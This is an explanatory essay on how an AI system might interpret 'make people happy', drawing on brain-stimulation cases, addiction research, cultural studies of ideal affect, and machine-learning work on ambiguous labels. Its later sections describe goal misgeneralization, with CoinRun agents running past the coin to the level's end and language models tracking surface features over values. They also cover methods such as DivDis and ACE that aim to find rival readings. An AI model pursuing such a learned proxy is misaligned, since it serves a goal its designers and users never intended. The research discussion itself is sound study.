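Helen Mayberg, a neurologist, pioneered deep brain stimulation for depression. The first patient she treated this way felt a sudden calm in the operating theatre, like noticing the first shoots of spring, and it vanished when the current stopped. Patients who reacted this way had a good chance of improving over the following months, but the lasting improvement was gradual and involved no euphoria. Mayberg told Nautilus that she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" and that the rest is up to them. Schlaepfer, who also treats depression with electrodes, disagrees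 with her about which feeling to change. He thinks the inability to feel pleasure is the central symptom, and he targets the reward system.

### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, distinguishes two things that people usually call pleasure or reward. *Liking* is the enjoyment of a reward when it arrives. *Wanting* is the pull of a reward, or of something associated with it, on attention and behaviour. The smell of coffee may draw someone into a café even if the coffee there is disappointing. Wanting in this sense differs from considered desire, because people can feel a strong pull towards something they have sincerely decided to give up.

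Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, explain how experiments on rats led scientists to stop believing that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produces pleasure. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so Berridge used these expressions to measure liking. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in key reward areas never ate or drank voluntarily, but they licked their lips as much as normal rats when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without showing any more enjoyment of it.

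Liking appears to depend on much smaller areas. When an opioid drug is injected into one spot of about a cubic millimetre in a rat's nucleus accumbens, the rat licks its lips at least twice as much at a sweet taste. Stimulating dopamine in the same spot makes the rat eat more but doesn't change the lip-licking. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* suggests that the fragility of these circuits may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer in life than intense desires.

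A rat's lip-licking is a proxy for enjoyment, much like the human smiles that Hibbard wanted machines to recognise, but studies of people support the same conclusion. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, give normal ratings to the taste of chocolate and vanilla milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too low to feel. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had pressed them equally, yet they had pressed the cocaine button more. Opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they believed was a placebo, but not for an actual placebo.

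Given these findings, many supposed pleasure electrodes may have produced mainly wanting. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* argues that stimulating the classic sites may cause only craving, which would explain the frantic pressing. HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* describes an early patient who fits this description well, a man with narcolepsy who carried a stimulator for 17 weeks and used the septal button most. It made him feel "good", as if he were approaching an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious.

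The argument is persuasive for the rats, since craving alone could explain everything Olds measured. It is less persuasive for the man in Tübingen, who had no button to press, rated his happiness at 10 and reported no anxiety. The woman with the thalamic electrode found her sensations pleasurable and probably craved them too, since she kept returning to them long after they had begun to ruin her life.

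### Drug euphoria

Far more people have taken drugs for pleasure than have had electrodes implanted. Heroin users commonly describe a rush of warmth followed by drowsy contentment, while cocaine users describe energy and confidence. These feelings can be real pleasure by ordinary standards, and most people who seek them do not become addicted. Robinson and Berridge cite estimates that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that fewer than 4% of patients prescribed opioids for pain develop a problem with them. Many people who misuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties.

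In addiction, the effort people make to get a drug may no longer match the pleasure it gives them. Doctors diagnose addiction partly by its effects on the rest of life, such as neglected work and damaged relationships, and by failed attempts to cut down. Robinson and Berridge propose that repeated use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people increasingly sensitive to drugs and to reminders of them, so their wanting grows while their liking stays the same or declines. The sensitivity can last for months or years after they stop using the drug, so they may relapse without being in withdrawal or expecting to enjoy it much.

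Tolerance, the weakening of a drug's effect with repeated use, can change how the drug feels. According to an older account, each dose produces pleasure and then an opposing unpleasant reaction. This reaction grows stronger with use, so the high weakens, the low deepens and people eventually take the drug mainly for relief. Nora Volkow and colleagues wrote in 2016 that people with addiction no longer feel the euphoria they felt at first. But some people with alcohol use disorder continue to enjoy drinking. Some rewarding effects also don't weaken. Morphine makes rats respond more readily for brain stimulation, and *Heroin and its metabolites* reports that this effect showed no tolerance after several weeks of increasing doses.

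Researchers still disagree about how much of addiction wanting explains, though neither of the two disputes described here undermines the distinction between wanting and liking. Some argue that opioid addiction does not depend on dopamine in the way that cocaine addiction does. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, answer that their theory covers both, but acknowledge the controversy. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders*, also from 2026, accepts that wanting can grow while liking levels off or falls, but calls incentive-sensitization theory incomplete because it neglects the processes that normally restrain motivation, such as frustration when a drug is hard to get.

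### Which features diverged

The table shows what happened to five features of happiness in these cases. "Function" covers health, self-care, work and relationships. "Endorsement" means the person approves of the state after thinking it over.

| Case | Felt pleasure | Craving | Reported satisfaction | Function | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-stimulating rats | Not measured | Rose, judging by behaviour | Impossible to ask | Fell when rats chose current over food | Impossible to ask |
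| B-19 | Rose | Rose, judging by behaviour | Not measured | No reliable evidence | Not measured |
| Woman with thalamic electrode | Rose | Rose | Not measured | Fell sharply | Changed repeatedly |
| Man in Tübingen at 4 volts | Rose to 10 out of 10 | Not measured | Not measured apart from mood | Not tested in daily life | Wanted a higher setting than 3 volts, then accepted the refusal |
| Cocaine users given a very low dose | None reported | None reported, but they chose the drug | Not measured | Not measured | Denied choosing it |
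| People with drug addiction | Often rises at first, may fall later | Rises | Varies | Often falls | Often falls, as many want to quit |

An important gap in the table is that nobody appears to have asked these patients how satisfied they were with their lives as a whole, the question most happiness surveys ask. The patients were all ill before the stimulation, so the anxiety and inactivity of the woman with the thalamic electrode may have come partly from chronic pain. Two of the best-known reports each describe only one person, and they are about 40 and more than 50 years old.

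None of these people had pleasure that was both intense and lasting. The man in Tübingen felt maximum happiness for part of one appointment. The woman used her stimulator for years, but with growing distress. A system that maximised felt pleasure would try to combine the intensity of the first case with the duration of the second, and no one knows what that would do to the rest of a person's life.

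### What each reading would recommend

Different interpretations of happiness would lead a system to treat the woman with the thalamic electrode very differently. A system that defined happiness as felt pleasure at each moment would turn up the current for as long as she enjoyed it. One that inferred happiness from what people pursue would return the stimulator whenever she demanded it, and would also give the cocaine users a drug they could not feel. A system that prioritized daily functioning would restrict her access to the stimulator so that she could eat, wash and see her family.

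The same readings lead to different conclusions about the man in Tübingen. Judged by felt pleasure or by his own rating of his happiness, 4 volts was better than 3 or 5. His request for more current also supports 4 volts, although he asked only to be a little happier. Judged by function, the best setting is unclear, because nobody observed him living at 4 volts. Synofzik refused the request based on a cautious guess about how it would affect the man's life.

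Denys's patient is a harder case for anyone who wants a system to respect people's judgement. She felt happy and asked to stay that way, but Denys switched off the device. A system that defined welfare as relief from her compulsions would have done the same, while one that defined it as happiness would have left the device on and perhaps stopped looking for a setting that also treated her illness.

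The theory that welfare consists in getting what one wants also splits in two here, because wanting can mean either craving or considered desire. The two usually agree, as when a hungry person wants lunch and sees no reason to skip it, so a system could not learn from ordinary examples which one to satisfy. They conflict in someone who craves heroin but sincerely wants to quit. Craving also varies with circumstances. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel little urge for a cigarette until a long flight is nearly over, though their opinion of smoking presumably stays the same throughout.

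Considered approval is hard to use as a guide for the woman with the thalamic electrode, because she both begged for limits on the stimulation and demanded that they end. A system would have to decide which request expressed her real judgement, whether to consult her while the current was on, and how to weigh her judgement against her pleasure and her health. Her doctors could see that she was neglecting her family and had an ulcer on her finger, but a system that received only her pleasure ratings would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

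## How cultures differ in the feelings and lives they call happy

People disagree about which features of happiness matter most, and some of the disagreement follows cultural lines. A system that learns "happiness" from one group's labels may therefore learn that group's version of it. Even labels for faces vary between cultures. In 1987 the psychologist Paul Ekman and colleagues asked people in several countries to match facial expressions with emotion words. *The cultural shaping of emotion* (Tsai, 2013) reports that 95% of the American participants matched a smile with "happiness", compared with 69% of those from Sumatra in Indonesia.

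### The feelings people want to have

Jeanne Tsai, a psychologist at Stanford University, distinguishes *actual affect*, the feelings a person has, from *ideal affect*, the feelings a person wants to have. People can report their ideal affect, so it is closer to a considered desire than to a craving. Tsai's affect valuation theory holds that the two differ, that culture shapes ideal affect more than actual affect while temperament does the reverse, and that people act to get the feelings they want.

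The theory sorts pleasant feelings by arousal, meaning how much energy they involve. Excitement, enthusiasm and elation are high in arousal, while calm, peacefulness and relaxation are low. Tsai expected Americans to value excitement more because their culture encourages them to change their surroundings, which takes energy. She expected East Asians to value calm more because their cultures encourage them to adjust to other people, which requires pausing and paying attention. Tsai, Miao and colleagues (2007) tested this explanation in a survey and three experiments and concluded that these two goals account for the differences.

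The main evidence came from two studies in *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Knutson and Fung, 2006). The first compared European Americans with East Asian Americans, and the second compared European American, Chinese American and Hong Kong Chinese college students. Participants rated how often they felt each listed state in a typical week and how often they would ideally like to feel it, both on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (all the time).

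In the second study, European Americans valued excitement more and calm less than the Hong Kong students. Chinese Americans valued excitement about as much as European Americans, and valued calm more than either other group. The groups did not differ significantly in how much excitement and calm they actually felt, so a system that only tracked people's moods would have missed these differences in what they valued. In every group, people with a larger gap between actual and ideal affect tended to be more depressed, though this does not show that the gap causes depression.

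Some students also described their ideal state in their own words. In Tsai's review *Ideal Affect* (2007), one European American wants to be happy and says this normally means doing something exciting. A Hong Kong student wants to be "quiet, serene, happy and positive".

### A larger test of the theory

Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, pooled the answers of 31,034 people from 124 datasets that research teams around the world collected between 2002 and 2023. European Americans still valued excitement more than East Asians did, by a modest 0.32 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen European American would value excitement more than a randomly chosen East Asian about 59% of the time.

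The finding about calm reversed, with European Americans now valuing calm slightly more than East Asians did, by 0.15 standard deviations. Tsai and colleagues think European Americans have come to want more calm since the first study, perhaps because of terrorism, financial crises, political division and social media. But their data show a rise of less than a fifth of a point on the five-point scale over 20 years, and the difference in trend between cultural groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The original result may have been partly due to the particular students who took part.

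All three groups also rated calm above excitement, so it would be wrong to say that Americans want excitement and East Asians want calm. East Asians also differ widely among themselves. South Koreans valued excitement more than Japanese people did by 0.85 standard deviations, well over twice the gap between European Americans and East Asians as a whole. Caring about relationships doesn't always lead people to value calm, either. According to *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk*, a comparison of Japan and Brazil, people in Latin American cultures value excitement over calm because lively displays of feeling help them form relationships.

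Tsai's team collected half of the data in the cultural comparisons, and the researchers did not register their analysis plan in advance. But the cultural difference in excitement also appeared in other teams' data and in unpublished data, which makes it the best-supported of the theory's claims about culture.

### How much happiness people would choose

In the 2025 analysis, European Americans and East Asians differed most over unpleasant feelings. East Asians were less averse to feeling dull or sluggish, and less keen to maximize pleasant feelings and minimize unpleasant ones. Both differences were about half a standard deviation. They suggest that groups may differ in how much happiness they want as well as what kind.

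Hornsey, Bain and colleagues surveyed 2,392 people in nine regions and then 5,650 people in 27 countries for *How much is enough in a perfect world* (2018). Participants chose their ideal level of happiness on a scale from 0 (only sadness) to 100 (only happiness and no sadness ever), as well as their ideal levels of pleasure, freedom, self-esteem and health. In the first survey, more than a third chose perfect health, but fewer than one in ten chose the maximum for happiness.

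Hornsey and colleagues expected more modest choices in cultures shaped mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism, traditions that treat good and bad experiences as connected and always changing. In the larger survey, people in these cultures chose an average of 72 across the five goods, compared with 78 elsewhere. When offered an imaginary pill that gave eternal youth, the median person in these cultures wanted to live to 100, compared with 150 elsewhere. However, the researchers classified countries by tradition and did not measure how participants thought, so the traditions may not be the cause.

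The wording of the happiness question also matters. *Two Sides of Emotion* criticises scales that run from negative to positive because they cannot register feelings that are both at once. Someone who wanted great joy and also room to grieve for a parent could not express this on a scale where more happiness meant less sadness. They might choose 80, the same answer as someone who wanted a mild, pleasant life.

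Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, argue that maximising happiness is an aim typical of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They asked about 13,000 people in 49 countries how an ideal or perfect person would answer a questionnaire on satisfaction with life. Nearly everyone wanted this person to be at least a little happy, but only about 15% chose the maximum. In Germany, 86% of participants thought the ideal was to be at least "very happy", whereas in Japan, Ghana, Pakistan, Nigeria and Bhutan at least 70% set the ideal lower.

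Krys and colleagues combined this survey with an older one and found that ideals were higher in countries that scored higher on measures of the five WEIRD traits, even after allowing for how satisfied people already were. But they compared national averages, which vary much less than individuals do, and they warn against drawing conclusions about individuals from such patterns.

The findings of the two research programmes appear to conflict on where people's ideals are highest. In the 27-country survey by Hornsey and colleagues, Mexicans had the highest ideals, averaging 84, while Germans averaged 72. Krys and colleagues found higher ideals in northwestern Europe, including Germany, than in Latin America. One explanation is that the questions were about different things. A German might think a perfect person would be thoroughly satisfied with life, but might not want continuous pleasure or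 a life without sadness.

South Koreans had the lowest ideal level of happiness in the 27-country survey, at 64, but they valued excitement at least as much as the other East Asian groups in Tsai's data did. A system therefore could not infer what kind of happiness people want from how much they want, or the reverse.

### Harmony and luck

Life satisfaction is only one idea of a good life. Krys and colleagues propose treating happiness as one part of well-being, alongside meaning, harmony and spirituality, and letting the importance of each part vary between people and societies. They describe research in Japan where people's happiness came with a fear of troubling others, and note that Japanese culture values ordinariness, quiet and harmony between people. Some African traditions also centre on harmony with other people and the physical world, while Islamic thought connects well-being with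 doing what is right.

Luck is another part of the concept. The German word *Glück* means both luck and happiness, and the English word "happy" comes from "hap", an old word for chance or fortune. Someone who still thinks of happiness as good fortune might hesitate to call a life happy if a machine had arranged every detail of it, however pleasant it felt.

### Three systems design a happier life

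The table describes three hypothetical systems, each trained on labels from a different group. The first group cares most about excitement, the second about calm, and the third about family harmony. These groups are invented, and real cultures overlap far more than they do. Each system learns to score situations by the feature its group cares about most. The first two rows are typical training examples. In the last three rows, the systems must design a much happier life for a 45-year-old music teacher.

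| Situation | Excitement | Calm | Family harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family dinner to celebrate a promotion | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Sleepless night after a family row | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Touring the world with a band | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Teaching a few pupils in a house by a lake | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Living with parents, children and grandchildren | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The three systems rate the dinner and the sleepless night the same way, so a test on ordinary cases would not tell them apart. But the first would send the teacher on tour, the second would move her to the lake and the third would fill her house with relatives. Each would rate at least one of the other designs below the family dinner.

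Moderation adds another ambiguity. Suppose the second group thinks that calm is good up to 7 and that more adds nothing. None of its training examples goes above 7, so the labels fit both "more calm is always better" and "calm is good up to 7". A system that learned the second rule would score the house by the lake at 7, the same as the family dinner, so moving the teacher would not raise the score.

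The modest gaps that Tsai measured between groups could matter a good deal to a system that looks for the best possible life. Suppose one system gives excitement a weight of 0.55 and calm a weight of 0.45, while another reverses these weights. Both score the dinner at 7. The first scores the tour at 7.75 and the lake at 7.25, and the second does the opposite. If each system picks the option with the highest score, the first chooses the tour and the second chooses the lake, so a small difference in average preferences leads to a large difference in how the teacher lives.

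### Artefacts, preferences or concepts

The differences between groups might be artefacts of how researchers ask questions. Some groups use the ends of rating scales more than others, and translated words may not match exactly. *Perception and Evaluation of 23 Positive Emotions* found that Hong Kong and Dutch students differed considerably in how pleasant, energetic and sociable they rated the emotions. The 2025 meta-analysis also tested whether people with the same underlying feeling or wish would give the same ratings in each culture. Only five of its 16 scales passed the strictest version of this test.

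Tsai and colleagues corrected for response style by subtracting each person's average rating from each of that person's answers and dividing by the spread of their ratings. The pattern was similar with and without this correction. The corrected ratings show which feelings someone prefers to others, but not whether they want more of everything, so they cannot be used to answer questions about amounts.

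Hornsey and colleagues offer other evidence that their results are not artefacts. People in Indonesia and the Philippines, Asian countries outside the five traditions, chose some of the highest ideals. The groups barely differed when rating an ideal society on similar scales, but they did differ when writing in an ideal lifespan, which involved no scale. The lifespan result is only indirect support, because wanting a shorter life is not the same as wanting less happiness. In the study by Krys and colleagues, response style would probably have worked against the result, because extreme answers are more common in less developed countries.

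To the extent that the differences are artefacts, a system should correct the labels and then treat them as evidence about a single goal. Otherwise it might do less for people who avoid the top of a scale. For example, it might stop easing a patient's distress once she rated her comfort at 7 out of 10.

People may instead share a concept of happiness but prefer different forms or amounts of it, just as they can agree on what music is but like different kinds. This fits the excitement findings well. A single reward function could then serve everyone by scoring how closely each person's feelings match the ones they want. The system would need to learn what each person wants, because their cultural group is a poor guide to it.

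The groups might also have different concepts of happiness. Tsai, Louie and Chen (2007) showed children aged three to five an excited smile and a calm smile, and asked which they would rather be and which was "more happy". European American children chose the excited smile more often than Taiwanese children did for both questions. The second question asks for a judgement about what happiness is rather than a preference, but small children may not separate the two, so this evidence is only suggestive. Labels in a training set are even less informative, because someone who marks only the excited face as "happy" may be reporting either what they think happiness is or which state they prefer.

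If cultures have different concepts of happiness, giving each person the feelings they want would not determine what an instruction to "make people happy" means. A grandmother and a father might both ask a companion robot to make the same toddler happy, but she might mean calm and content while he means thrilled. The toddler is too young to say which she would prefer. The robot would need to identify the conflicting meanings of "happy" in its labels and compromise between them. Otherwise, it would follow the meaning used by whichever adult's group supplied its training data.

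## Training a system to produce several readings of a happiness label

A robot can compromise between a grandmother's meaning of "happy" and a father's only if it has learned both, but ordinary training teaches it only one. Training adjusts the robot's internal settings until it makes few errors on the examples. If several rules would achieve this, it learns whichever one its design makes easiest to find. Some researchers have therefore tried to train systems that produce several *candidate readings*, meaning different ways to extend a label that all fit the examples.

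### One reading by default

The classic case comes from the game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on computer-generated levels where the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

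Langosco and colleagues expect a system to learn a proxy instead of the real goal when the proxy uses simpler features, when the network's design favours those features, or when the proxy gives more frequent feedback. It is hard to predict which feature the system will learn. In another of their tests, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour had mattered more than shape.

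When the experimenters broke the correlation by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it much more reliably. This remedy requires someone to know in advance which features will stop occurring together. A designer could add people with frozen facial muscles to a set of videos about happiness, for example, but only after thinking of that case.

### Values and surface features in language models

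Language models learn from much more varied material than a game-playing agent does, which might help them look past surface features. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Each prompt described 5, 20 or 40 choices that an imaginary user had made between two AI assistants. The preferred assistant always combined the same moral value with the same surface feature. For example, the user might always choose an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally.

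The final question swapped the surface features. The model had to predict whether this user would choose a harm-avoiding assistant that writes informally or a fair one that writes formally. The experimenters measured how often the prediction followed the value. Random guessing would give a rate of 0.5, but the models averaged 0.30, ranging from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

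Giving the models more examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning often focused on the surface features. Explicitly telling them to go by the deeper value raised the average only to 0.33.

A low score is not necessarily a mistake, because the examples fit both readings equally well and some people do care about formal writing. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting from the value is not always reasonable. When they checked the scenarios with human participants, people who were told what a user valued predicted the intended choice 91% of the time. The models faced a harder task, so this does not show how people would have scored on it. The result with explicit instructions is harder to excuse, because those instructions removed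 the ambiguity. The models did well when told which value each option represented, which suggests they had trouble working out the value behind a series of choices.

All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores may not hold for current ones. The design would still be a good test of whether an assistant understands someone's happiness. Suppose a woman's best evenings all involve old friends and red wine. An assistant that learned only the surface pattern would suggest wine on a night when her friends were away.

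### Goals learned one after another

Developers usually train an AI system in several stages, and what it learns in one stage can affect how it interprets the next. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using 108 agents that learned to find coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve agents learned a single goal, such as reaching a red cross, and the other 96 learned two goals in sequence. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, with 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs. Some objects had colours or shapes that had not appeared in training.

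The agents' preferences were fairly coherent. The experimenters scored each object using some of the pairs, and these scores predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the other pairs. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, the reverse of what happened with the yellow gem. The easiest feature to learn presumably depends on details of the network and the task.

Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more valuable and the agents learned less about the new one. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which every feature has a value, and training on a goal raises the values of its features until they add up to a target. If all features are equally easy to learn, the rule is

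w′ = w + [(T − w·φ) / (φ·φ)] φ

where w lists the old values, w′ lists the new ones, T is the target, and φ has a 1 for each feature of the current goal and a 0 for every other feature.

Suppose the target is 2 and all values start at 0. A companion robot first learns to seek people who smile and say they are happy, which gives smiling and saying so a value of 1 each. It then learns to seek people who smile and feel content. Smiling already supplies 1 of the 2 points, so training adds only half a point each to smiling and contentment:

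| Feature | After the first stage | After the second stage | If the second stage had come alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Saying "I am happy" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Feeling content | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The robot now values a smile three times as much as contentment, although the second stage gave it no reason to do so. The full model also accounts for some features being easier to learn and for the network confusing one feature with another. It predicted the agents' preferences well, but a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order probably has a fairly small effect. The experiment used only one type of network and one training run for each sequence of goals, but it suggests that a system's reading of "happy" could depend on the order of its training stages, even though that order is irrelevant to what happiness is.

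### Diversify and Disambiguate

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposed DivDis, a method that trains one network to produce several readings of the labels and then chooses between them. In one example, the labelled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier could get every one right by recognising either the animal or the background. Labelling one photograph of a cow in the desert would show which reading the designers meant.

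The method works as follows:

1. Collect labelled examples, along with unlabelled examples from the new conditions, such as photographs of both animals in various places.
2. Build a network with several outputs, called heads. The heads share the layers that extract features from an image, but each makes its own prediction.
3. Train every head to match the labels, and at the same time train the heads to answer independently of one another on the unlabelled examples.
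4. Find the unlabelled examples on which the heads differ most, ask a person to label a few of them, and keep the head that gets the most right.

Step 3 minimises this total loss, in which fᵢ is the i-th head and the numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count:

Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

- **L_xent**, the cross-entropy, penalises a head for giving a low probability to the correct label on the labelled examples. It keeps every reading consistent with the training data.
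- **L_MI**, the mutual information, measures how much one head's answers on the unlabelled examples reveal about another's. It compares how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the heads answered independently.
- **L_reg** penalises a head if its overall mix of answers is far from an expected mix, such as the share of cows and camels among the labels. It prevents a head from calling every unlabelled animal a cow.

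Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because a head could reverse all of another head's answers on the unlabelled examples while relying on the same feature. Suppose each of two heads classifies half of the unlabelled faces as happy. If they agree on half of the faces, knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's, and L_MI is zero. If they agree on every face or on none, L_MI reaches its maximum of one bit.

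Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds in which every labelled waterbird appeared over water and every labelled landbird over land. They scored each method by its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis with two heads got 82.4% right, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained separately. Separate networks tend to learn the same easy feature, so training more of them does not produce rival readings. With four labels from the new conditions, DivDis also beat two methods that used 128.

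The method also did well on medical images, identifying tumours in scans from an unfamiliar hospital with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the next-best method. It did less well on a standard test using photographs of celebrities, with only 55% accuracy on the hardest group. A rival method reached 81.1% on that group when tuned with group labels, but only 40.6% when tuned without them.

People can sometimes choose a head without labelling anything new. In one test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a picture of a car or truck. A visualisation of a single training image showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Similarly, a psychologist might reject a head that relied only on people's mouths.

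### Faces and words that conflict

Aligned AI, the company Armstrong and Gorman founded, built a benchmark called HappyFaces around the label "happy". Each image shows a face with the word HAPPY or SAD written on it. In the labelled images, every smiling face has HAPPY written on it and every other face has SAD, so a classifier could learn to recognise either the expression or the word. The unlabelled images can include all four combinations of expression and word. An algorithm has to produce one classifier for expressions and one for words, without any information about which combination an unlabelled image shows.

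Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* points out that either reading could be right, since the designers might want a program that extracts text from images. Once an algorithm has both classifiers, a person can choose between them by labelling one image of a smiling face with the word SAD on it. That label also determines how the algorithm should treat every later image, so it uses the person's time more efficiently than labelling unfamiliar images one by one.

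The *mix rate* is the percentage of images in which the face and the word conflict. A low mix rate makes the task harder because few images show that the two can conflict. The benchmark measures success by the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers get more than 90% of the test images right, and by average performance at mix rates from 0% to 30%, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

An algorithm can score 0.75 by mostly random behaviour, so only higher scores indicate success. For example, an algorithm might learn to read the words and use that rule for both classifiers. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of word and expression, it would get all the words and half the expressions right, an average of 75%.

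Aligned AI compared DivDis with its own method, "extrapolate", and a variant for low mix rates. It reports a score of 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and an average of 0.903 between 0% and 30%. DivDis tended to work best at a mix rate of around 50%.

The DivDis loss explains this pattern because it penalizes mutual information between the heads. At a mix rate of 50%, expressions and words are independent, so the correct pair of classifiers has no mutual information. At 10%, the correct classifiers agree on nine images out of ten. If half the faces are smiling, their mutual information is about 0.53 bits, and the penalty pushes the heads away from the right answer. Real evidence about happiness probably has a low mix rate too, since most people who smile and say they are happy are at least fairly happy.

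One reader thought the benchmark was really a clustering task. An algorithm could divide the unlabelled images into four clusters and use the labels to identify the two in which face and word agree. The two ways of assigning the remaining clusters would then give the two classifiers. Another question was how to stop entrants from cropping the images so that one classifier received only the face and the other only the word. The suggested answer was to ask them not to, because cropping relies on already knowing what the features are. This shortcut isn't available for happiness, because nobody can crop a video to separate a man's contentment from his habit of saying that he is fine.

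Aligned AI had not published its method when it reported these scores. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman also described using the company's technology to find the rival readings in the story of the tanks and the weather in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. A reader who asked for technical details was told they would appear in a forthcoming paper.

### Two candidate rewards in CoinRun

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to an agent that has to act, using Aligned AI's proprietary Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, receiving no reward, and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each.

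ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one typical image for each. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps using its own estimate of the chosen reward. A "prudent" version of the agent pursued the average of the two rewards without asking a person to choose.

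The experimenters tested the agents on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, sometimes jumping or dropping at random | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the reward | 71.70% |

The standard agent probably beat random movement only because it avoided monsters and holes better. In one level, where the coin was behind the agent, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. ACE therefore seems to have found the intended goal, and the prudent agent's score shows that this helped even without a human choice.

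The evidence has some weaknesses. The algorithm's developer ran the test, and outsiders cannot tell from the paper how much the result depended on this game. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues did not compare it with an agent trained on randomly placed coins, which would have shown how many of the missed coins a capable player could reach. CoinRun also suits the method because two readings are enough to describe the ambiguity.

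### What a "happy" label records

Some labels are explicit about what they record. For example, MPLab, a laboratory at the University of California San Diego, offers a set of 4,000 face images labelled 1 for a smile and 0 for no smile. The label "happy" is less clear. It might record a person's expression, the emotion the person felt, the labeller's guess about that emotion, or the labeller's approval of the situation. These readings agree on the first two clips in this invented example but not on the others:

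| Clip | Person smiles | Person feels happy | Labeller thinks so | Labeller approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bride laughing with friends | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commuter swearing at a missed train | No | No | No | No |
| Shop assistant smiling through a migraine | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Runner grimacing but elated at the finish | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gambler beaming after betting the rent money | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

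DivDis could train on the first two clips and use the others as unlabelled data. But the labeller does not know about the shop assistant's migraine and would label her "happy". If her clip were in the training set, the cross-entropy term would penalise a head that tracked real feelings for being right about her. In the selection step, the labeller provides a label when the heads disagree about her, and that label also favours the head that predicts what labellers think. Asking the shop assistant herself would avoid this mistake.

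Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, removed some of the guesswork by asking people about their own emotions. Online workers watched 61,046 silent clips, each about 14 seconds long. For each clip, they chose the emotions it evoked most strongly from a list of 27 and rated the intensity of each from 1 to 10. About 13 people rated each clip, and the dataset keeps the full range of their answers.

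These labels have their own ambiguity because they describe the viewer rather than the person on screen. If a man slips on ice, viewers may report amusement while he is in pain. In clips of parties and reunions, the viewers and the people on screen may well both enjoy themselves. Training only on clips like these would not determine whose happiness the system was meant to increase. DivDis might give each reading its own head if the unlabelled clips included enough falls.

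The experimenters also asked workers which of two clips was more pleasant, and tried to predict the answers from the emotions other viewers had reported. Joy alone predicted 51% of the comparisons, while all 27 emotions together predicted 89.6%. A system that interpreted "wellbeing" as "joy" would therefore have predicted these preferences barely better than chance.

The contrast results partly from how the experimenters chose the pairs. One criterion was that the two clips evoked similar emotions, which makes any single emotion less informative. They also kept a comparison only if at least eight of nine workers agreed on it. This makes the labels more reliable but discards the cases most likely to separate one reading of "pleasant" from another. Anyone training a system to find rival readings would want to keep those pairs as unlabelled data. Mazeika and colleagues also warn that their workers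 may not represent diverse cultures, and they discourage using the labels in deployed systems.

### Dependence on the data and the network

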